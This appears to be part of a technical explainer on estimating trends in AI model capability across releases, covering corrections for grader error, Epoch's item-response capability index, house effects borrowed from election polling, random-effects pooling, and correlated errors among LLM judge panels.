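An evaluator who can't measure a grader's errors precisely may still be able to put limits on them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that limits on sensitivity and specificity translate into limits on the true rate. Suppose the new grader version's measured errors on release 4 are exact, and that on release 3 its sensitivity is also 0.95 but its specificity could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Release 3's true rate then lies between 63.3% and 69.4%. Even before allowing for sampling error, the change from release 3 to release 4 could be anywhere from −4.0 to +2.1 points, so the developer can't tell whether the model improved.

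For a trend, knowing that a grader's error rates are stable matters more than knowing exactly how large they are. If the rates are the same on both releases, the corrected change is the raw change divided by J, so it has the same sign as the raw change whenever J is above zero. If J is between 0.45 and 0.65, the corrected fall is between 1.0 and 1.5 points, again before sampling error.

Limiting a grader's possible error rates can also make an estimate more precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the true rate and grader error rates that best fit all the data, while keeping the error rates within set intervals. The method calculates these intervals from the labelled answers, so it needs no outside knowledge. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, with the largest gains when labels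 were scarce. Allowing the grader's error rates to differ between high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

These limits are risky because they may be wrong. Shen and colleagues show that fixing the error rates at wrong values causes a bias that remains as the evaluator collects more data, while the gain in precision shrinks. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly warns that significance tests using such limits can produce too many false positives if the grader is worse than the evaluator assumed.

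Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, try to do without human labels by running a grader on each answer several times and inferring its error rates from the pattern of verdicts, assuming only that J is above zero. A grader that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again, so its repeated verdicts are far from independent even when the true label is fixed. The usual version of this method assumes that they are independent.

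Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 verdicts from seven models, ten per answer. On a balanced subset, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, the usual method's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value calculated from human labels. With a version that allows for correlation between repeated verdicts, 90% of the intervals on the balanced data contained that value. This version works best when J is large, meaning that the grader accepts good answers much more often than bad ones. At J = 0 it accepts both equally often, and the true rate can't be estimated however many verdicts are collected.

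## How are different benchmarks joined into one scale?

Human labels can correct an automated grader because people and the grader judge the same answers. Two benchmark suites contain different questions, so scores from one can't correct scores from the other in this way. A developer with scores from ten suites still needs to combine them into one trend, and the obvious method is to average the percentages.

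Averaging each model's available scores can rank a weaker model above a stronger one when the models have scores on different tests. One table from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, covers three mathematics tests: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice for a US competition) and FrontierMath (much harder problems). GPT-5 has 87% on OTIS and 25% on FrontierMath, an average of 56%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a far weaker model, has only a GSM8K score of 91%, so its average is 35 points higher than GPT-5's.

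Comparing models only on tests they have both taken avoids this mistake, but the shared tests may be too easy or too hard to show a difference between them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS. A successor had little room to improve on GSM8K, and could have been noticeably better at mathematics while still failing nearly every OTIS problem.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

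The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and doesn't require every model to take all of them. It relies on an item response model, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. School testers developed such models to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

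C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula resembles the one behind Arena's ratings, with a test in place of the opponent, but adds the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles.

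| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty better than WeirdML does, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. The slope also determines how many ability points a gain in score represents. The invented suite's rise from 77% to 80% would be 2.2 ability points if the suite had WeirdML's slope and 0.85 if it had ARC-AGI's. The evidence for the gain would be equally weak in both cases, because the error bar shrinks by the same factor as the gain.

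The same score gain also reflects a larger gain in ability near the ends of the curve. On ARC-AGI, moving from 50% to 52% takes 0.4 ability points, while moving from 95% to 97% takes 2.5. A few lucky answers therefore distort the ability estimate far more on a nearly saturated test.

### How the tests connect

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and one model takes both. It scores 73% on the easy test, which puts its ability 10 points above that test's difficulty, and 27% on the hard test, which puts its ability 10 points below. The two difficulties are therefore 20 points apart. If a second model scores 50% on the easy test and a third scores 50% on the hard test, the third model's ability is 20 points higher than the second's, even though they have no test in common. Nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so a program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and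 slopes together from many overlapping results.

Those results can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. As with Arena's ratings, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change them either. Someone therefore has to fix two values, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

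*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, set the WinoGrande test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had an ability of about 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The numbers have no meaning on their own, so GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The 2025 fit and the current one

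Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Epoch has since changed the statistics:

| | 2025 fit | Current fit |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Noise in scores | Treated alike on all benchmarks | A separate noise level for each benchmark |
| Models included | At least four benchmark scores | At least four scores between 10% and 90% |
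| Fixed points | One benchmark's difficulty and slope | Two models' abilities |
| Uncertainty | A sensitivity range | A 90% credible interval |

Least squares finds the values that minimize the total squared gap between actual and expected scores, here with a small penalty on extreme values. To get error bars, Ho and colleagues shifted one model's ability estimate until the misfit grew by 5%. The resulting range shows how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it isn't a confidence interval.

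The Bayesian fit produces thousands of sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that fit the scores better appear more often. Epoch AI reports each AI model's average ability across these sets, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, the true ability has a 90% chance of lying in that interval. Actual scores scatter around the expected score according to a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. The scatter narrows near 0% and 100%, but the curve relating ability to expected score flattens faster. At an expected score of 95%, the scatter is 44% of what it is at 50%, while the curve is only 19% as steep, so an ability estimate from one score is about 2.3 times less precise.

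Separate noise levels are hard to estimate for benchmarks with few scores. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale to measure how fast AI prices are falling, but used one noise level for all benchmarks because some of the separate estimates collapsed. Epoch's fit pulls each benchmark's noise estimate toward a typical value, which probably prevents this problem.

Fixing two models also changes what the error bars mean. Epoch rescales every set of values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models therefore have no error bars, even though their scores are as noisy as the others. Their noise is included in the other models' error bars, which describe positions relative to the two fixed models. The effect of this noise grows with distance from the fixed models. If chance makes the gap between them 5% too wide before rescaling, a model that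 should score 140 gets 139.5, and one that should score 170 gets about 168.

Two releases with similar abilities share most of this error. An evaluator should find the uncertainty of a change by subtracting one release's ability from the other's within each set of values and measuring the spread of the differences. Combining the two published intervals as if they were independent would count the shared error twice.

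The values in a trend should also come from the same fit. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's value can shift when new results for other models arrive. Epoch has published values of about 144 and about 147 for OpenAI's o3, a difference that might look like progress between successive releases.

### Finding the benchmark that disagrees

After the fit, the evaluator can calculate each score's residual, which is the actual score minus the expected one. A release with an ability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, so a score of 75% leaves a residual of +16 points. If the previous release had a residual near zero, performance improved much more on WeirdML than on the other benchmarks, and the evaluator can look for the cause there.

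Ho and colleagues found such patterns on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

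A residual can have more than one cause, since leaked questions or a better scaffold could also raise one company's scores on one benchmark. Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the published group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size (average p = 0.22), so the comparison neither establishes nor rules out an effect.

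Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that, for the first two, Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. These indices can show a sudden jump in one field, but they can't show that mathematics has improved faster than coding over several years, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

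### One ability or several?

The index gives each model a single ability score, which is consistent with the strong correlations between benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one common factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores.

However, a common factor need not be a single skill. Kearns argues that in ordinary factor models it mostly reflects model size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. In the alternative Kearns proposes, the structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than ordinary factor models and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws. But it requires each AI model's size, which companies seldom publish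 for their leading models.

The remaining quarter of the variance can matter for a trend. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. If a company's new release shows more of this pattern than its last one, its combined score may barely change while its coding improves and its vision gets worse.

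Even one benchmark can mix abilities. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied 1,000 models' answers to the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Models' total scores followed their accuracy in other subjects more closely than their accuracy in science and mathematics. The top 50 models by total score left out about 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics.

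The index can be extended to several dimensions, but the data are sparse. One extension has four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a single ability does. However, its data contain only about 6% of the possible scores, and repeated runs found different dimensions until the researchers added assumptions, including that later releases in a family tend to be better. An evaluator who uses this extension to check whether a release improved is therefore assuming part of the answer. Zhu tried to test whether one dimension was enough, but the public data were too sparse to tell. Ho and colleagues defend the single number as the simplest version to try first. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

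### Is every point worth the same?

According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that the spacing comes from the logistic curve Epoch chose for its formula, not from the data.

Ho and colleagues' checks support the critics. They replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted left-out scores just as well (the line explained 86.8% of the variation and the curve 86.4%). Yet the two shapes give different sizes for the same improvement. On a given benchmark, a rise from 85% to 95% is equal to one from 50% to 60% under the straight line, but three times as large under the logistic curve. Combining benchmarks of different difficulty evens out some of this difference, so the choice of shape affects the overall trend less than it affects the gap between two neighbouring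 releases.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the spacing between models. Zhu's scale relied on ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones, and six of them showed signs consistent with leaked questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but it reduced the estimated annual fall in the price of AI at constant quality from about 59% to 32%. With a more cautious treatment of measurement error, the estimate went from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu concludes, "Agreement on rankings therefore does not license claims about levels or increments."

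Epoch concedes that other things people care about may not rise in step with its index. To make the numbers easier to interpret, it publishes the benchmark scores to expect at each level, and it noted at the launch that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to a familiar unit such as hours, but that this makes the result harder to interpret. An evaluator can use the index to argue that release 4 is better than release 3, but would need further evidence to show that the improvement was twice as large as the previous one.

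### Which tests and scores go in?

Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that current models have not yet saturated, so that the index can still distinguish the strongest models. But this also makes the choice of tests depend on the models. When companies train models to reason at length, researchers write more tests of long reasoning, and "general ability" gradually shifts toward what the newest models do well. This could make progress look faster, which complicates any claim that it is accelerating. Epoch AI also notes that its difficulty ratings reflect how hard a task is for AI models, not for people.

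Ho and colleagues tested whether the choice of benchmarks mattered by randomly dropping some of them, 100 times. The leading models' estimated progress stayed close to 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend does not depend on any small group of benchmarks. But every subset came from the same collection, so a bias shared by the whole collection would not show up in this test.

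Missing scores can also bias the estimates, depending on why they are missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard distinction between three kinds of missing data. If a server failure deletes some results, they are missing completely at random, and the estimates become less precise but not biased. If evaluators stop giving old tests to new models, whether a score is missing depends on the model's release date, which is known, so a suitable statistical model can account for it. If a developer leaves out a score because it is low, whether the score is missing depends on the score itself. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that, among models of equal ability, whether a score is missing is unrelated to its value, and acknowledges that its estimates may be biased otherwise.

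A developer can raise its model's estimated ability considerably by publishing only its best results. Suppose it runs six equally informative benchmarks, each of which would estimate ability with a standard error of 5 points, and publishes only the best four. The average of those four estimates would be about 2.4 points too high. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the index also biases estimates upward by taking a model's best score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. A release tested in more settings has more chances of a lucky result.

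Epoch replies that it runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others from independent leaderboards, which publish them whether or not they favor the developer. This helps, but less so for the benchmarks that link old models to new, which matter most to the scale. In the data that Zhu took from Epoch's collection, developers had reported 19% of the scores on most benchmarks but 40% on the ten linking benchmarks.

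The fit also treats benchmarks as independent after accounting for ability. But if a release is unusually good at coding, it will score higher than the fit predicts on every coding test. Suppose five coding benchmarks have residuals that correlate at 0.5. Their design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so they carry about as much information as 5/3, or 1.7, independent tests. Counting them as five makes the interval too narrow and gives coding too much weight in the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge the weighting problem. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions. They suggest fitting individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, but many benchmarks don't publish question-level results. Without those results, an evaluator can refit the index with one benchmark from each group of similar ones and check whether the trend holds.

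### Checking the scale against other measures

Zhu found that abilities on the price study's scale had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models and of 0.88 with release date across 757. Across 69 models, those with higher abilities also tended to rank better in Arena's human voting (a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value). But Zhu comments that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks." Newer models are better at most things, so any measure that roughly follows ability will correlate with release date and with other such measures. The match with Epoch's index is even weaker evidence, because both scales use Epoch's collection of scores.

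In a harder check, Zhu estimated abilities separately from each of five benchmarks that publish results for individual questions. The median rank correlation with the overall scale was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10. A model's overall ability is therefore a poor guide to its performance on some specific tasks.

None of these checks tests whether the scale correctly measures the change between two successive releases, which is where votes and benchmarks disagreed in RSI Arena. Zhu's estimates were most precise for the most capable fifth of models, with a median standard error of 0.08 compared with 0.19 for the least capable fifth, mainly because evaluators test leading models on more benchmarks.

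### When a weighted average is enough

The Artificial Analysis index avoids much of this complexity by giving models the same tests with fixed weights. Anyone can see how much each test contributes, and a developer can't raise the average by withholding a bad result.

A weighted average assumes that a percentage point on a given test is equally valuable at 20% and at 90%, and its weights depend on somebody's judgment of what matters. Replacing a saturated test also requires a bridging run.

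A weighted average is usually better for comparing two consecutive releases evaluated on the same unsaturated tests, because the evaluator can use a paired standard error. An item response model is worth its extra assumptions when a series runs for years and no single test suits both the first and last releases. Epoch's version accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so an evaluator has to include ratings based on human votes by another method.

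## How can all the instruments be combined into one trend?

An item response model puts benchmarks on one scale, but a developer may also have acceptance rates from human raters and an automated grader. To combine them all, the evaluator models how the underlying quantity produces each instrument's score, including errors, and then estimates that quantity from the scores.

### The full model

For instrument i and release t, the model is

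yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢθₜ + dᵢₜ + sₜ + eᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the score.
- θₜ is the underlying quantity. It equals the previous release's value plus a change, and that change is what the evaluator wants to know.
- aᵢ is the instrument's offset. An easy test or a lenient grader has a high one.
- bᵢ is its slope, the number of points the score rises when θ rises by one.
- dᵢₜ is drift, an instrument effect that differs between releases. It covers a new grader version, a leaked question set, or a grader that happens to like the new release's style.
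- sₜ is an error that all the instruments share in release t.
- eᵢₜ is random noise, whose size the standard error gives.

Researchers have built parts of this model for graders. *AGORA* (2026) gives each automated grader its own slope and thresholds between marks, so a grader whose marks barely change with quality has little influence on the result. *BayesJudge* (2026) treats human raters and automated graders as separate sources of information about one hidden verdict, each with its own kinds of error.

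*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines votes between two answers with marks for single answers. It uses one formula for the probability of the votes and another for that of the marks, puts the same model abilities into both, and finds the abilities that make all the data most probable. A weight, set to one half, determines how much each kind of data counts. The paper also estimates that GPT-4, the grader in its data, favoured OpenAI's models by 0.41 in log-odds, enough for one of them to win 60% of its contests against an equally good model from another company.

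With only two releases, the evaluator can simplify the model by subtracting one score from the other, which removes the offset:

change in score = bᵢ × change in θ + change in drift + change in shared error + noise

The invented example has only three such changes, one per instrument, which aren't enough to determine all these unknowns. To pool them, we have to assume that every slope is 1, that the shared error is the same in both releases, and that the changes in drift are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation of that distribution is the between-instrument spread, τ. Under these assumptions, each instrument's change has an expected value equal to the change in θ and a variance of SEᵢ² + τ².

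The assumption about slopes means that a given change shifts the scores on all three instruments by the same number of points, and nothing in the example's data supports this. If the raters' slope were 0.5, their drop of 2.0 ± 4.6 points (± standard error) would represent a drop of 4.0 ± 9.2 on the common scale, and their result should get a quarter of its current weight.

### House effects in election polls

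Political scientists developed a similar model to follow public opinion. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), Jackman studied 66 polls that five organisations published before Australia's 2004 federal election. In his model, each poll result equals true support on that day, plus the polling organisation's constant bias, plus sampling noise. Pollsters call this bias a house effect, and it corresponds to an instrument's offset. True support follows a random walk, so each day's value is the previous day's plus a random step.

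Differences between pollsters accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls. One online poll underestimated support for the governing Coalition by 5.7 points on average, and a mostly face-to-face poll underestimated it by 4.9, while Galaxy, a telephone pollster, was within 0.1 points.

Jackman could estimate these biases only because the election revealed the true level of support. Without that fixed point, he writes, "the model unravels", because adding 3 points to true support on every day and subtracting 3 from every organisation's bias would leave the predicted polls unchanged. In a version written before the election, Jackman had assumed that the organisations' biases averaged zero. The election result showed that on average they had underestimated the Coalition by 2.8 points.

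Constant biases cancel out of a trend, but an error that all the instruments share can distort it if the error changes between releases. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018), measured shared error in 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level elections. The polls missed the result by about 3.5 points on average, roughly twice what their stated margins implied. Much of this error was common to all the polls for an election, and this shared part averaged about 2 points in races for senator and governor and about 1 point in presidential races. Polling organisations have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout can skew all their polls in the same direction. Averaging more polls doesn't reduce this shared error.

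### An error that every instrument shares

Suppose the scores on all three instruments in the example had risen by 2 points. The new release might be 2 points better. Or it might be no better, but have learned a confident style that impresses raters and graders, while leaked questions raised its suite score by the same amount. Both explanations predict identical scores, so no statistical method can distinguish between them from the scores alone.

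*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. Its method looks for hidden factors behind the scores of several automated graders, without using human labels, and separates quality from confounders such as length. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining graders. But the method has to decide which factor is quality. By default it picks the one that explains the most shared variation, on the assumption that good graders agree mainly about quality. If all the graders strongly prefer long answers, that factor could be length. For such cases, the paper suggests using a small anchor set rated by people.

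AI evaluation has no equivalent of the election result that polls can be checked against, but a developer can create something close. Experts can check a few hundred answers from each release in depth, or the developer can track real outcomes, such as whether a project's maintainers merge the code. These checks have to cover both releases, because a fixed set of old answers can show that a grader changed, but not that the new release has learned to produce answers the grader scores too highly.

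Without an anchor, the evaluator has to state a belief about the shared error. Evaluators usually leave the error out, which amounts to assuming it is exactly zero.

### Pooling the three changes

The formula for pooling is a weighted average that favours precise instruments:

pooled change = Σwᵢdᵢ / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²)

standard error = 1/√(Σwᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the change on instrument i. After the corrections described earlier, the change is +3.0 points (standard error 1.57) for the suite, −1.2 (4.2) for the automated grader and −2.0 (4.6) for the raters. With τ = 0, the weights are 1/1.57² = 0.406 for the suite, 0.057 for the grader and 0.047 for the raters. The pooled change is (0.406 × 3.0 − 0.057 × 1.2 − 0.047 × 2.0)/0.510, or +2.1 points.

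| | Share of weight: suite / grader / raters | Pooled change | 95% interval | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw changes, naive errors, τ = 0 | 21% / 73% / 6% | +4.9 ± 0.8 | +3.2 to +6.5 | over 99.9% |
| Corrected changes, τ = 0 | 80% / 11% / 9% | +2.1 ± 1.4 | −0.7 to +4.8 | 93% |
| Corrected changes, τ = 3 | 55% / 24% / 21% | +1.0 ± 2.5 | −4.0 to +5.9 | 65% |

In the first row, a developer pools the results before correcting them. The raw grader result gets 73% of the weight because it is based on 4,000 answers per release, even though its rise came from the switch to a new grader version. If the grader had marked ten times as many answers, its share would have been 96% and the pooled change +5.9.

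After the corrections, Cochran's Q is 1.7 (p ≈ 0.42), so chance alone could explain the remaining differences between the instruments. The probabilities of improvement assume a flat prior, which treats every possible change as equally plausible before the results are seen. A reader who expects new releases to be better would assign higher probabilities.

The grader's standard error of 4.2 comes from the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the more precise PPI++ correction, it would be 2.4, and the pooled change with τ = 0 would be +1.5 ± 1.3, with an 88% probability of improvement. The added precision would lower the estimated probability of improvement here because the grader's corrected result is negative and would get more weight.

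These figures all assume that the shared error did not change. Suppose the developer thinks it could easily have changed by 2 points in either direction and gives that change a standard deviation of 2. The variance of this change adds to that of the pooled change, so the result with τ = 0 becomes +2.1 ± 2.4, with an 80% probability of improvement. Adding questions or raters would not reduce this part of the uncertainty.

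### How large is the between-instrument spread?

Raising τ from 0 to 3 lowered the probability of improvement from 93% to 65%, so the choice of τ matters more than most of the earlier corrections. Medical researchers face the same choice when they pool clinical trials. A common-effect analysis sets τ to zero and assumes every trial measures the same effect, while a random-effects analysis lets the true effects differ.

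Röver, Bender and colleagues explain τ in two ways in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020). About 95% of the true effects lie within 1.96τ of their average, and the median gap between two of them is 0.95τ. If τ is 3, most instruments' true changes would fall within 6 points of the average, and two instruments would typically differ by about 3 points even with unlimited data.

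The usual estimate of τ compares Q for k instruments with k − 1, its average under chance alone:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

The weights here are those for τ = 0, and a negative estimate is set to zero. In the example, Q is 1.7 and k − 1 is 2, so the estimate is zero. But a standard 95% confidence interval, which includes every value of τ consistent with the scatter of the three changes, runs from 0 to about 17 points. At the top of that range, the changes measured by different instruments would be almost unrelated.

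Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that studies in medicine and social science can seldom be assumed to share one true effect, whatever a heterogeneity test finds. The case against assuming one true effect (τ = 0) is at least as strong when the instruments are a fixed-answer test, a human panel and a language model that grades other models' work.

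If the data can't determine τ, the evaluator needs a prior. This is a statement, made before seeing the results, of which values are plausible. There are several possible sources for one.

The same instruments' record on earlier releases is the best source. After correcting each past change, the developer can calculate how much the instruments differed beyond their noise. *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity* (Turner, Jackson and colleagues, 2014) did this for medicine, deriving priors from 14,886 earlier meta-analyses. A developer with six past releases has far less data, but that data is more relevant to its own instruments.

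Known instrument effects can also help the developer choose τ. If adding headings to an answer raises the acceptance rate by 3 points with no change in content, and releases differ in how many headings they use, a τ of a few points is plausible. Without such evidence, the developer can consider how far apart two instruments' true changes could reasonably be. The gap is below 2.8τ about 95% of the time, so a developer who would be surprised by a gap of more than 8 points should choose a τ of about 3.

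Fixing τ at a single value still overstates how precisely it is known. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) recommends averaging the results over all plausible values of τ, each weighted by the prior and by how well it fits the data. A common prior is the half-normal, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, which makes small values the most plausible and very large ones unlikely. With a scale of 3, it puts 95% of its probability on values of τ below 5.9. Averaging with this prior gives a pooled change of +1.4 ± 2.3 points in the example, with a 76% probability of improvement.

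Röver and colleagues note that overestimating τ is usually less harmful than underestimating it, because an overestimate makes the conclusions more cautious. They also recommend choosing the prior in advance, so that nobody can suspect the analyst of adjusting it to get a preferred answer.

A pooled average and its standard error can hide how much the individual results disagree. Higgins and colleagues built an artificial set of 80 trials with wildly different effects that had the same average and standard error as eight real trials that agreed closely. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) contains a real case. It tested whether ten examples in the prompt help language models with scientific problems, and pooled the tasks in each subject as if they were separate studies. In economics, the examples lowered accuracy by 12.8 points. In chemistry, the average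 change was only −5.3 points (p = 0.24) because the examples helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

Higgins and colleagues therefore also recommend predicting the effect in a new study. In the example with τ = 3, the true change on a fourth instrument of a similar kind would probably lie between −6.7 and +8.6 points. That range is much wider than the interval for the average, and it is the relevant one for a customer about to test the new release on their own task.

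### Why three graders are not three votes

A developer who finds the automated grader too uncertain may add two more. If k graders each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The term in brackets is the design effect again, with graders in place of questions. Dividing k by it gives the number of independent graders that would be equally informative. As k grows, this number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ.

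Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between graders' errors on 400 pairs of answers for which the better answer is known. Three Gemini models had an average error correlation of 0.42, which makes them worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.42), or about 1.6 independent graders. If three such graders each estimate the change between releases with a standard error of 4.2 points, and their errors in the change are equally correlated, their average has a standard error of 3.3 points. Treating them as independent would give 2.4 points.

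Choosing graders from different companies did not make their errors independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate than the Gemini models, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. The cause is unclear. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for weaker models, the correlation between the leading models hardly changed.

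Other studies find some benefit from variety, though not much. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 grader set-ups to check product data and found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

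Correlation between graders also limits the accuracy of a majority vote. Under the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), three independent graders that are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 90% of the time. At a correlation of 0.42, this falls to 82%. Kohli found that the best single grader did as well as the whole panel or better, while the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. A panel's value therefore needs to be checked case by case. In Kohli's tests, more sophisticated voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent graders.

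Mixing weak graders with strong ones adds independent information, but the mixed panel can still be less accurate than a few strong graders because the weak ones are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, whose errors were almost unrelated to those of the leading models (a correlation of 0.07). This raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

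For a trend, the developer should first average the graders' verdicts on each answer, as with repeated answers to one prompt. In samples of 100 pairs from one part of their data, Hossain and colleagues found that counting every verdict as a separate observation produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where the correct test found none. The developer can then enter the averaged verdicts into the combined model as one instrument.

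The panel's members should also stay the same from one release to the next. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that graders from four families of open models favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes between models. This preference was closely related to how much probability the grader assigned to the answer's wording, so a release trained on text from the grader's family could score higher without being better.

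Correlations between graders' errors on single questions don't show exactly how correlated their errors are in the measured change between releases. To estimate that, all the graders have to mark labelled answers from both releases. Human raters can also share errors with an automated grader. If the people whose labels corrected the grader also served as raters and judged release 4 more harshly, the changes measured by the grader and by the raters would both be too low, and pooling them would count one error twice.

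### Extending the trend to many releases

With a longer series, modeling the scores is better than modeling the changes between them. If release 4 gets a lucky score, its gain over release 3 looks too large and release 5's gain over release 4 looks too small. Successive changes therefore have negatively correlated errors, and an analysis that treats them as independent gets the uncertainty wrong. A model of the scores avoids this problem because it includes release 4's noise only once.

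The evaluator estimates all the releases together, as Jackman did with the days of a campaign. Later results can therefore shift earlier estimates, as in Epoch's index. An instrument doesn't have to score every release. If it skips one, the estimate there relies on the other instruments. A new instrument's first score adds no information about the trend because the instrument's offset is still unknown. The instrument becomes useful once it has scored a second release.

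An instrument's offset has to be free to jump when the instrument changes. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) allowed such a jump for a pollster that started to include an online sample. If the developer has done a bridging run, the result becomes the prior for the jump. The 300-answer bridge described earlier would give a prior of 6.7 points with a standard error of 1.85.

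The model also needs a prior for how much θ changes between releases. If the prior allows large changes, each release's estimate depends almost entirely on its own scores. A prior that favors small changes makes the trend smoother but can hide a real jump. If the prior builds in an improvement at every release, the evaluator should also show the result with an average expected change of zero.

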